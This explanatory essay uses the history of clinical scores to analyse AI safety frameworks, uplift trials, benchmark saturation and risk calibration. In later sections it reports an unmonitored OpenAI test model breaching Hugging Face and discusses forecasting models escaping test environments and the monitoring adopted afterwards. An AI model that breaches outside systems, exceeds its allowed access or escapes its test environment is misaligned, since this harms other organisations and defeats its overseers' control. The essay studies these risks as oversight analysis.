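Canadian emergency departments see about 185,000 alert, stable patients a year who may have injured their necks, but only 0.9% of them have a fracture, according to Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007), in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol*. Doctors order X-rays or CT scans for most of these patients. The Canadian C-Spine Rule is meant to identify those who don't need imaging. A doctor orders an image if the patient is 65 or older, had a dangerous accident, or has tingling in the arms or legs. Otherwise the doctor looks for a reassuring sign, such as the patient having walked since the accident. If there is one, the doctor asks the patient to turn their head 45 degrees each way, and a patient who can do this needs no image. Unlike a severity score, the rule gives a yes or no answer without adding up points.

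*Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of the rule at 12 hospitals with 11,824 patients. The researchers paired hospitals that ordered images at similar rates and randomly chose one from each pair to introduce the rule. Doctors at the chosen hospitals agreed to follow it, attended an hour of teaching and received pocket cards. They also had to tick the rule's criteria on the order form, or give a reason for overriding it, before the imaging department would process the request.

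| Share of patients who had neck images | Year before | Year with the program | Following year, without reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hospitals that introduced the rule | 61.7% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Six hospitals that did not | 52.8% | 58.9% | 61.7% |

The hospitals with the rule started with more imaging than the others, so some of the fall could have been a return to normal. But that would tend to bring the two groups closer together, and the hospitals with the rule ended up doing less imaging than the others. The effect also lasted for a year after the researchers withdrew the reminders, when the hospitals didn't know that anyone was still collecting data.

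Doctors didn't follow the rule perfectly. They filled in its section of the form for 86% of the patients they sent for imaging and interpreted the rule correctly for 83%. No hospital missed a fracture, though the researchers could check the rule itself against only 23 serious injuries in this trial.

### Why the neck rule worked

A doctor might learn from a SUPPORT forecast that a patient had a 30% chance of living two more months. The forecast didn't recommend an action, and the doctor, the nurse and the family could each wait for someone else to start the conversation. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, a protocol for a later study, describes how people in intensive care, when unsure, usually continue aggressive treatment, often without reconsidering it. The neck rule, by contrast, recommended a specific action to the person who was about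 to take it, and the order form recorded what that person did.

The lack of a named action can't explain EPOCH's weak result, because the children's score came with specific recommendations for when to call for more help, as The Hospitalist reports. A simpler explanation is that the two trials measured different things. Stiell and colleagues' neck trial counted the decision that its rule was supposed to change, while the main outcome in EPOCH depended on several further steps. Staff had to notice a high score, call someone, get the right treatment and give it in time, and the child had to be one whom treatment could save. If the neck trial had used serious harm to patients as its main outcome, it would have found no difference either, because no patient in either group was seriously harmed.

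A rule can fail even when it applies to an observable decision and names both the action and the person who should take it. Stiell's group ran a nearly identical trial at the same time with a rule for CT scans of the head. Scanning rose from 62.8% of patients to 76.2% at the hospitals that introduced the rule, and from 67.5% to 74.1% at the others. The features that made the neck rule work would have predicted success for the head rule too. But the hospitals that introduced it had begun at about the lowest rate the rule was likely to achieve, so there was little unnecessary scanning to remove. Many doctors also said afterwards that they could get around the form without consequences.

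Trials can detect an effect on deaths. A more recent American trial of a different warning system, with over 60,000 hospital stays, found that patients whose care teams used the system had about a 36% lower risk of death.

AI safety frameworks vary in how much they resemble the neck rule. OpenAI's High level requires a specific action, putting safeguards in place, before a release that outsiders can observe. A framework that says a company "may consider" pausing is closer to a SUPPORT forecast. But OpenAI can override its written guideline, as it did in part when it continued some work on Astra. Decisions about models used only inside the company are also much harder for outsiders to see than a release.

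### People with and without a model

AI researchers also run randomized trials, but they randomize access to a model. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a difficult task with an AI model and another attempts it with only ordinary internet resources. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes when developers might run such trials. A developer may first compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it considered safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test whether the model removes a particular obstacle for an attacker, or have novices work through a harmless simulation of a longer sequence of steps.

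Four large studies appeared in 2026, two of them on biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a real laboratory, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on problems they solved on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covered hacking and was done for Britain's AI Security Institute. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) was Amazon's study and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

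| Study | Participants | Task | Effect of having a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Practical biology over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without a model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | About 4.2 times as accurate |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, from novices to technical users | Hacking exercises | Mostly no significant difference |
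| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little specialist training | Written plans, which experts graded | Clear improvement in one of four areas |

People can know the right answer and still fail in the lab, which may explain why the two biology studies seem to contradict each other. The difference between their results may show how far a good benchmark score is from practical help. The studies also differed in quality. Ten of Zhang's participants weren't randomized, because they alternated between working with and without a model in a fixed order. Hong's team randomized everyone, and the people who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

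Hong's trial had the same weakness as EPOCH because success was rare. Only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks, four with a model and five without. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate, but they had 77 and 76. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the steps. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have given no help or quite a lot.

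The models caused some of the failures because they often gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back through the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, they found that only 29 people in the model group had used a plan that could have worked, and that as many as 41% of them may have managed the practical part. The original count had suggested that 56 people chose suitable materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which made the failures look like a lack of manual skill. Newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

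Results in cybersecurity went out of date even faster. Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial from September 2025 to January 2026 and found that hardly anyone could finish the harder exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest one, a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical users. RAND published these results in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer AI agents had solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The agents needed almost no guidance, so a novice's skill made little difference.

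A null result in an uplift trial is therefore a poor reason to keep a newer model in a low tier. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of model, task and users. It is also becoming harder to keep the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a commercial model at home. Hong's team blocked AI models on the study computers, and only four people in the internet group said they had occasionally used one.

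Recruiting people who resemble real attackers is also hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls a truly representative group "probably impossible". Most of Hong's participants were undergraduates, who presumably differ from terrorists in motivation and training.

### From a threshold to an action

Amazon's study is the clearest example of a trial that informed a developer's decision. The researchers decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise a plan they already had. The experts who graded the plans didn't know who had used the model.

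Only the radiological area met this standard. Amazon then added training data to address the problem, updated its content filters and tested again, and the model no longer crossed the threshold.

In the same data, the number of areas flagged depends on how the threshold is worded. Experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the area, and Amazon's cut-off for this was 10%. A threshold based only on expert-level instruction would have flagged all four areas, while the one based on improvement over public tools flagged one. Many safety frameworks use phrases like "significantly help", and a developer that hasn't said which of these measurements it means could defend either result.

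Uplift trials can thus test whether a model that reaches a capability threshold actually helps people. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, although earlier trials often had only eight to ten participants.

But a trial that gives some people a model and others none can't show whether putting the model in a higher tier reduces harm. Amazon had no comparison group for that part of its work, and its staff might have fixed the radiological problem just as quickly if they had read the results without any threshold. OpenAI also restricted Astra's hacking abilities after rating the model Critical, but AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face during a test, which was a good reason for caution even without a framework.

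### A trial of the framework itself

None of these studies tested whether a safety framework changes a developer's decisions. A trial could not feasibly measure the effect on catastrophes, since even EPOCH had too few deaths to give a clear answer. A trial of the effect on decisions would be much easier and could start with invented cases. O'Brien, Aberegg and colleagues (2009), in *Results from the national sepsis practice survey*, sent intensive care specialists descriptions of patients with identical APACHE II scores to learn what else influenced their forecasts and their advice on continuing treatment.

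For AI, researchers could write up test results for a dozen fictional models and send them to people who work on release decisions or advise on them. Everyone would see the same results, but a randomly chosen half would also see each model's tier and the safeguards that the tier requires. For each model, people would choose between releasing it, adding safeguards first and stopping work on it. Suppose 40% of people would delay a particular model without seeing its tier, and 60% would if they saw it. With 100 people in each group, the study would have a slightly better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study should include models just below a threshold, because a label of "not High" could make people less careful about a model that nearly qualified as High.

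People may be braver with a fictional model than with one their company needs to sell, so a second study should look at real decisions. A developer makes few major releases, but its staff start a great many smaller jobs, such as running a powerful model with access to software tools. Before each job, the company could require staff to fill in a short form, where they would state the model's tier, confirm that monitoring is on and explain any exception. It could introduce the form to one team after another in random order and use the teams still waiting as the comparison group. This is called a stepped-wedge trial. *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients* (Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan for one to test the neck rule with ambulance crews.

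The main outcome would be the share of jobs that ran with the required monitoring, taken from computer logs rather than the forms. An outside evaluator should do the counting. The trial should also continue for some months after the company stops sending reminders, and someone should read the written exceptions, since the doctors in the head-scan trial had learned that nothing happened when they ignored the rule.

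## Outcome studies: whether a score keeps its meaning across years and populations

A trial measures how using a score affected the patients who took part while it ran. To learn whether the score keeps its meaning a decade later or in another country, researchers follow large numbers of scored patients and count how many die. They have found that a score can still rank patients well years after its predicted risks have become badly wrong.

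### Ranking patients and predicting their risk

Suppose a score gives five patients these risks of dying in the hospital, and two of them die.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Died |
| B | 50% | Survived |
| C | 40% | Died |
| D | 20% | Survived |
| E | 10% | Survived |

There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. In every pair except C with B, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, so the score's discrimination is 5/6, or 0.83. Researchers call this number the area under the curve, because it equals the area under a curve that plots the share of deaths above each possible cut-off against the share of survivors above it. A perfect score has an area of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

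To check calibration, we add up the predicted risks. They come to 2.0 expected deaths, which matches the two patients who died. A second score that halved every risk would have the same area under the ROC curve but predict only one death.

Five patients are far too few to test a score. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, usually death. It also explains why one good test isn't enough. When researchers tried a formula for predicting Covid-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, the results varied so much that a hospital adopting the formula could plausibly see anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the predicted number of deaths.

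### Apgar scores and newborn deaths

The best evidence that a simple score can keep its meaning over time comes from a public hospital in Dallas. *The continuing value of the Apgar score* (Casey, McIntire and Leveno, 2001) covers 151,891 babies born there between 1988 and 1998, excluding twins, babies with malformations and those born before 26 weeks. Among full-term babies, 244 per 1,000 of those with a five-minute score of 0 to 3 died within 28 days, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 of those who scored 7 to 10. Among premature babies, the rates were 315 and 5 per 1,000, and Science Blog (2001) gives 72 per 1,000 for those who scored 4 to 6.

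Some doctors had wanted to replace the Apgar score with the acidity of blood from the umbilical cord, because a laboratory measures it and nobody has to judge it by eye. Casey and colleagues found that full-term babies with the lowest Apgar scores (0 to 3) were 1,460 times as likely to die as those with high scores. For babies with very acidic blood, the corresponding figure was 180. This comparison may overstate the Apgar score's advantage, because the size of such a ratio depends on how extreme a group the cut-off selects, and a score of 0 to 3 may pick out a smaller and sicker group than the acidity cut-off does.

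The link with death has held up elsewhere. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in about a million Scottish births between 1992 and 2010, babies who scored 0 to 3 were about 359 times as likely to die in their first week and about 31 times as likely to die in the following three weeks.

The Apgar score is much less useful for predicting illness. Huang, Yitayew and Rozycki (2024), in *The contribution of low Apgar scores in identifying neonates with short-term morbidities*, studied ten illnesses among 15,542 newborns in Virginia. They predicted each illness from facts such as how early the baby was born, then checked whether adding a low Apgar score improved the prediction. The improvement was significant in only 5 of 40 comparisons. It was largest for brain damage from lack of oxygen, where the area under the curve rose from 0.75 to 0.94, but doctors often use a low Apgar score to make that diagnosis.

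The Apgar score has probably lasted so well partly because Apgar attached no fixed probability of death to each value. As newborn care improved, fewer babies died at each score, but a baby with a 3 was still in much more danger than a baby with a 9.

### EuroSCORE and safer surgery

EuroSCORE does estimate the probability that a patient will die in the hospital after heart surgery, but its estimates became inaccurate. The surgeons Samer Nashef and François Roques developed EuroSCORE using data from about 20,000 patients who had surgery in eight European countries by the end of 1995, and published it in 1999.

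The first large warning came from *The logistic EuroSCORE in cardiac surgery* (Bhatti, Grayson and colleagues, 2006), which compared predicted and actual deaths among 9,995 patients in north-west England. The table compares this result with later figures from *EuroSCORE II* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 2012), an international study, and from 317,292 British and Irish operations described by Van Calster and colleagues.

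| Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Ireland, 2001 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| North-west England, 2002–2004 | 5.7% | 3.3% | 1.7 |
| 43 countries, 2010 | 7.6% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| Britain and Ireland, 2011 | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |

Predicted death rates rose because patients were getting older and sicker, while the actual death rate fell because surgery, anesthesia and care after operations improved. Surgeons may also have become more willing to operate on risky patients. But the score still ranked patients by risk almost as well as before. In Britain and Ireland the area under the curve stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so anyone who checked only discrimination would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual deaths.

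A score that predicts too many deaths can make a bad hospital look good. In north-west England, EuroSCORE predicted a death rate of 5.7%, but the actual rate was 3.3%. A hospital there with average patients and a death rate of 5% would have looked better than predicted, even though its rate was well above the region's. Bhatti and colleagues therefore wanted the score recalibrated before anyone used it to reassure people about results.

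Nashef's group collected data on 22,381 new patients over 12 weeks in 2010, refitted the equation and replaced some items. Under the old score, for example, chest pain counted as unstable if the patient was getting a particular drug through a drip, which was no longer a good test. For 5,553 patients whose data they had set aside, the new version predicted a death rate of 3.95%, and the actual rate was 4.18%. Its area under the curve was 0.81, only slightly better than the old score's 0.79 in the same study.

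The project's own history, on the EuroSCORE website, attributes the fall in deaths to better measurement of results. That is a generous view of the score's influence, since surgery might have improved anyway. But if it is even partly right, EuroSCORE went out of date partly because it helped reduce deaths.

EuroSCORE II seems to be drifting too. *Is EuroSCORE II still a reliable predictor for cardiac surgery mortality* (2023) cites several papers in which it overestimated risk, although it ranked 4,034 patients in Milan well by risk. *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery* (2026) reports that it underestimated risk among patients having a repeat heart operation, with 1.46 times as many deaths as predicted. The same equation can predict too many deaths in one group and too few in another, and a single average would hide both errors. Nashef's group has begun work on EuroSCORE 3.

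### SOFA after 29 years

SOFA's scoring criteria went out of date, although the score gives no probability of death and so could not overpredict deaths. For the heart and circulation, a patient got 2 points for a low dose of dopamine or any dose of a related drug, dobutamine. Doctors now use dopamine much less, and in recent data only 0.9% of patients had exactly 2 points for circulation, so one of the scale's five steps was almost unused.

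SOFA's developers wrote in 1996 that any score requires "regular re-evaluation". Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues quote this statement in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (2023) and add that perhaps the time had come. They list treatments that the score ignored, including machines that take over the work of the heart or lungs.

The revision, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025. Sixty specialists proposed changes, and *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. Under the new rules, 8.9% of patients get 2 points for circulation.

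The area under the curve rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 with the revision, but many individual scores changed. In an American database of 289,000 patients, 40% had a lower total under SOFA-2, typically by 3 points, and 11% had a higher one. A 3-point difference could matter a great deal when a hospital is ranking patients for ventilators. Doctors also have to relearn what a given total means. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (2026) describes the clinical implications of the differences as still uncertain.

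### "Mild" injuries and "pink" babies

Doctors have long used the Glasgow total to call a head injury mild (13 to 15), moderate (9 to 12) or severe (3 to 8). The total describes how responsive a patient is when examined, not how much damage the brain has suffered. In a 2019 American study by Lindsay Nelson and her colleagues, 53% of people with a "mild" injury still had some limitation in daily life a year later, compared with 38% of people who had injured other parts of the body.

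In 2025 Geoffrey Manley and a large international group proposed a new framework for describing brain injuries. It keeps the Glasgow score, adds the pupils' response to light, and combines these with brain scans, blood tests for proteins from damaged brain cells, and other factors that affect recovery, such as earlier illness and social circumstances. The framework should describe an injury better than one number can, but nurses can't repeat the brain scans every hour, and being easy to repeat helped make the Glasgow scale popular.

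The color item in the Apgar score depends on judging blueness, which Apgar noted in her 1953 paper was harder in some babies because of skin pigmentation. Yet Jackson found that most American teaching materials still describe a healthy baby as "pink", which poorly describes many healthy Black newborns. She suggests "flesh-toned" instead. She also cites research in which the five-minute score was less strongly linked to death among Black babies than among white ones.

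That research can't show that the color item is to blame. Black babies in the United States die at about twice the rate of white babies for many reasons, and the score may reflect unequal care without adding to it. Jackson thinks the item does less harm than its wording suggests, because a white, waxy coating covers every newborn's skin, most babies are paler at birth than they will be later, and a single point shouldn't decide anyone's treatment. Oxygen sensors avoid the need to judge pinkness by eye, but they tend to read too high on darker skin.

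### How long corrections took

| Score | How people found the fault | Time to a correction |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE | They compared predicted deaths with actual deaths | 6 years from the English warning, 13 from publication |
| SOFA | Specialists saw that treatment had changed, and patient data confirmed it | 29 years from publication |
| Glasgow total as a label for brain injury | Researchers followed "mild" cases for months | 51 years from publication of the scale |
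| Apgar color item | Apgar described it in her first paper | Incomplete after 72 years |

EuroSCORE, the only one of the four scores that gave a probability, was corrected fastest. Anyone with hospital records could show that it was wrong and by how much, while people could argue for decades about whether the Apgar score's "pink" criterion was a serious problem. Four cases don't prove a rule, and heart surgeons had an unusual incentive to check EuroSCORE because others used it to judge their results. The comparison is still worrying for AI, because OpenAI's "High" and Google's "Critical" come without any probability that could be checked against outcomes.

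AI developers also have much less time to correct a score. Most of EuroSCORE's items still made sense after 17 years, when Nashef's group replaced it. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to December 2025 as in the two years before. A threshold that took six years to correct would be wrong for several generations of models.

A fixed danger threshold could become too strict or too lenient over time while looking as precise as before. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it solves half of a set of hacking problems. That result may come to mean less danger if software companies use AI to repair their programs, and it will mean more if better tools let beginners get more out of the same model.

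### When models reach the top of the scale

The Epoch index has to combine many benchmarks because each one soon stops separating the best models, which researchers call saturation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and leading models have since scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, and the remaining differences between leading models may be noise.

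METR tried to build a scale with a higher ceiling. It paid programmers to do a range of tasks and timed them. A model's score is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. GPT-4 scored 4 minutes, and GPT-5 scored about 3 hours. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and the model had solved some of the hardest ones, so METR could no longer tell where its ability ended. METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

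Later in 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached the top of METR's scale. Longer tasks would extend the scale, but they are expensive. At METR's minimum of $50 an hour, one programmer's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

Clinical scores have upper limits too, but these rarely cause trouble. Nearly all healthy babies have an Apgar score of 9 or 10, and no one needs to know which of them is healthiest. Patients rarely reach the limit at the dangerous end of a scale. In one part of the SOFA-2 study, only four of about 338,000 patients reached the maximum of 24, and all four died. AI benchmarks, however, saturate at the dangerous end, where a developer most needs to know whether a new model is slightly or vastly more capable than the last one. A developer should therefore treat a perfect score on a hacking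 test as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

### Twelve releases without a catastrophe

New benchmarks can restore the ability to rank models, but calibrating a score requires data on outcomes. Suppose a company has released 12 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If the releases were independent and each carried the same risk p, the chance of no catastrophes would be (1 − p)¹², which is about 5% when p is 22%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 12 releases without a catastrophe therefore rule out only risks above about 22% per release.

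There may be other good reasons to think the true risk is tiny, but the clean record is too short to show it. The company would need 299 clean releases to bring the upper limit on the risk down to 1%, and about 30,000 to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

Counting conversations instead of models gives the same upper limit on the next model's risk, even though there are far more conversations. Suppose the 12 models had a billion conversations each, with no catastrophe. The upper limit is then about 1 in 4 billion per conversation. But the next model will also have a billion conversations, so the upper limit on its total risk is about 22%.

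The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats all releases as alike. A clean record with older, weaker models is partly evidence about a risk that no longer exists, like a EuroSCORE prediction based on operations from 1995.

Checking a predicted risk properly is even harder. If catastrophes followed 1% of releases, it would take about 10,000 releases to collect the 100 cases that Van Calster and colleagues recommend. Safeguards would also distort the results, as treatment does for patients.

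### The breach of Hugging Face

Developers can learn from smaller incidents and near misses, where something went wrong but did little damage. The most important so far is probably the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased model that OpenAI was testing but not monitoring was responsible. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

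This is a rare and valuable observation for calibration because OpenAI judged a model's ability, chose its precautions accordingly, and then saw the judgment fail. One case can't show how often such judgments fail, but it does show that the process could miss an ability serious enough to affect another company. It also shows that OpenAI had been too confident rather than too cautious, despite a policy of treating test results as a lower bound.

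Besides issuing a new rating, OpenAI began rewriting its framework and required monitoring during an important kind of training for all its most capable models. The monitoring checks the model's internal activity at every step and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost, which suggests OpenAI took the mistake seriously.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so in principle researchers could use them the way Casey and colleagues used deaths, but they would first need to know how many tests ended without an incident. Casey's group could calculate a death rate because the hospital had recorded every birth, including the thousands in which nothing went wrong. Outsiders know about the breach of Hugging Face but not how many similar tests OpenAI had run safely. If the breach occurred in one of 12 such tests, the underlying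 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%.

Better monitoring makes incident counts harder to compare over time. If OpenAI detects twice as many incidents next year, its models may be more dangerous, or it may be noticing more of what they do. Developers should therefore report both the number of incidents and how much of their testing they monitored.

It is also hard to know which near misses matter. The specialists who designed SOFA-2 wanted to add points for gut failure, but when Ranzani and colleagues tested the proposed gut score on 406,469 patients, it had no association with death, and they dropped it. AI experts could easily choose a type of incident that seems as relevant as gut failure did but is unrelated to catastrophes, and they would have no data on deaths to test it against.

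A finding that models with higher benchmark scores are involved in more incidents could also be misleading. Van Calster and colleagues describe a program that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an area under the curve of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched on age, other personal characteristics, and details such as scanner type and the urgency of the order, the area fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the program's apparent accuracy had come from circumstances associated with fractures. Newer AI models have higher scores, but also more users and more access to tools, so researchers would need to compare models that people use in similar ways.

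A more direct approach is to check developers' forecasts of what their models can do. Before each test, the evaluators would write down the probability of each worrying result, such as a model finding a way out of its test environment. If they made 200 forecasts of 10% each over a year, they should expect about 20 of those results. If 45 occurred, their forecasts were too low by a factor of more than two, and they could correct the next ones as Nashef's group corrected EuroSCORE, but within a year. A forecast for the test that led to the breach of Hugging Face would have been especially useful, because a written figure of 1% would have been much harder to explain away afterwards than a general belief that the model was not yet that capable.

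## Observational data: what happens to scores when something depends on them

Nashef's group could use deaths to correct EuroSCORE because a death is hard to misreport. The items that go into a score are easier to bias. A surgeon decides whether a patient's cough counts as chronic lung disease, and a midwife decides whether a newborn's feet are pink. Once money, reputation or extra work depends on these judgments, scores may be inflated. Researchers look for inflation by comparing records from before and after something came to depend on a score, or records from people with different things at stake.

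### Sicker patients in New York

In 1989 the New York State Department of Health began collecting data on heart bypass operations. It published death rates by hospital in December 1990 and by surgeon a year later, after the newspaper Newsday sued for them. To be fair to surgeons who take difficult cases, the state compared each surgeon's deaths with the number a formula predicted from the patients' recorded risk factors. A surgeon who lost 4 of 100 patients when the formula predicted 3 deaths would look a third worse than average. If he recorded enough additional risk factors to raise the prediction to 4, he would look average with the same number of deaths.

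Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995 how often surgeons' patients had certain conditions on record.

| Risk factor | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |

Surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients in those years, but kidney failure can't have become seven times as common among them in two years. Better recording is a more plausible innocent explanation. Before 1989, nobody had much reason to record a bypass patient's lung disease on a state form, and omitting a real disease is as much an error as inventing one. The state also checked samples of hospital records, which would have discouraged hospitals from making up diagnoses. Most of the rise also came before the state published any surgeon's name, though hospitals knew from the start that the state was measuring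 them.

However, both honest and dishonest additions make later patients look sicker than earlier ones, so surgeons seem to have improved more than they did. Edward Hannan and his colleagues, who worked on the state's program, reported that the actual death rate fell 21%, from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992. The risk-adjusted rate fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The two drops differ because the patients' recorded risk rose by about a third. If none of that rise was real, surgeons improved by only 21%.

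Some of the improvement was real. Eric Peterson and colleagues later studied Medicare data on older patients, which didn't depend on what surgeons wrote on the state's forms. They found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide between 1987 and 1992.

### Lighter babies in Germany

It is hard to tell from New York how much of the change was deliberate. A German study gives a clearer answer because it had many cut-offs to compare. Since 2003, German hospitals have received more money for premature babies with lower birth weights, and the payment jumps at eight cut-offs. Hendrik Jürges and Juliane Köberlein (2015) examined birth weights from before and after the payments changed and estimated that hospitals had moved at least 12,000 babies into a lower weight class by 2010 and earned more than 100 million euros from it.

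Better scales or more careful weighing could change the recorded weights, but they wouldn't move weights below a cut-off more often than above it. They also wouldn't explain why the shift was larger where the payment jumped more, or in hospitals that went on to treat the babies and so received the money. A few grams make little difference to a baby, and the person at the scales may have thought of recording a slightly lower weight as rounding.

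### Treatment that moves patients up the list

In October 2018, after the top level had become crowded, the United States replaced its three levels of priority for adult heart transplants with six. The new levels depend largely on the treatment a patient is getting. A patient on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs can qualify for the first level, and a patient with a balloon pump, which inflates inside the main artery to help the heart, can qualify for the second. Many patients on strong heart drugs alone, who might have reached the top level before, now rank lower.

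In an early study, Rebecca Cogswell and her colleagues found that about 10% of transplant patients had been on temporary mechanical support under the old rules and 41% under the new ones. That comparison exaggerates the change in doctors' behavior, because the new rules gave hearts to patients on such devices first. Their share of transplants would have risen even if doctors had treated everyone as before.

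The patients whom hospitals added to the waiting list are better evidence, because the new rules didn't select them. William Parker and his colleagues found that hospitals listed more patients with balloon pumps and fewer on the drugs. Hospitals also asked for more exceptions, which let a patient wait at a higher level than the written criteria allow. As a result, the top levels held more patients than planners had expected.

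Doctors had a defensible reason for this. A balloon pump is poorly suited to a wait of several months for a heart but may be sensible for a wait of several days, and the new rules shortened the wait for patients who had one. An exception can also be right for a patient who doesn't fit the criteria. But a balloon pump can cause bleeding and cut off blood flow to a leg. The incentive seems to have changed how doctors treated patients here, whereas in New York it changed what they wrote down.

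### Perfect newborns

Someone who wants a case to look less serious will give it a higher Apgar score. In 2015 Amos Grünebaum and his colleagues published an analysis of 13.8 million American birth certificates from 2007 to 2010. They included only full-term single babies of normal weight.

| Where the baby was born, and with whom | Babies with a perfect 10 after five minutes |
|---|---|
| Hospital | About 3.7% |
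| Birth center, certified nurse-midwife | 16.4% |
| Home, certified nurse-midwife | 36.9% |
| Birth center, other midwife | 52.6% |
| Home, other midwife | 52.4% |

Women who give birth at home are generally at low risk, and midwives send many of those who develop complications to a hospital. That could explain why few babies born at home score 5 or 6. It doesn't easily explain the perfect scores, because healthy babies usually still have bluish hands and feet after five minutes. In birth centers, one group of midwives gave a 10 about three times as often as another, and the women they cared for probably didn't differ that much.

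Grünebaum's group reported in 2013 that a five-minute Apgar score of 0 was about ten times as common in home births with a midwife as in hospital births. A score of 0 means the baby has no heartbeat, which is much harder to bias than a judgment about the color of a foot. If babies born at home had more tens because they were healthier, they should also have had fewer zeros.

Grünebaum and several of his colleagues are hospital obstetricians who have long opposed planned home births, so they had a position to defend too. Hospital staff may also give a 9 out of habit without looking closely at the baby's feet, so some of the error may be theirs. But a midwife at home often scores a baby she has just delivered, which Apgar warned against, and a low score may raise doubts about her work.

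### A reading just below the alarm

On a ward that uses NEWS, a pulse of 90 scores no points and a pulse of 91 scores one. If that point brings the total to 5, the nurse has to call a doctor. Niels Egholm Pedersen and colleagues studied early warning records from about 168,000 Danish patients and reported irregular bunching of values near some cut-offs, on the side that scores fewer points.

From 2004, family doctors in Britain earned money for patients whose high blood pressure they had brought down to 150 or less. Iain Carey and colleagues found that, in the doctors' records, readings just below 150 became more common relative to readings just above it.

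This pattern can arise without anyone lying. Suppose a patient's true pulse is exactly at the cut-off, so each reading has an even chance of being above it. A nurse who takes one reading will record a high pulse half the time. If she repeats only the high readings and records the second result, she will record a high pulse a quarter of the time. Repeating a surprising measurement is good practice, but repeating only the inconvenient high ones lowers the average recorded pulse.

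AI developers can make the same mistake by looking for errors in alarming test results and accepting reassuring ones. OpenAI checked Astra's perfect score on a hacking test by running a new test. The second result was also alarming, and OpenAI acted on it. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a developer checks surprisingly low scores as carefully as surprisingly high ones.

### What developers have at stake

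Recorded severity rose in New York, Germany and the transplant system, where a more serious case brought credit, money or a better chance of a heart, but it seems to have fallen in home births and on hospital wards, where a more serious case meant blame or more work.

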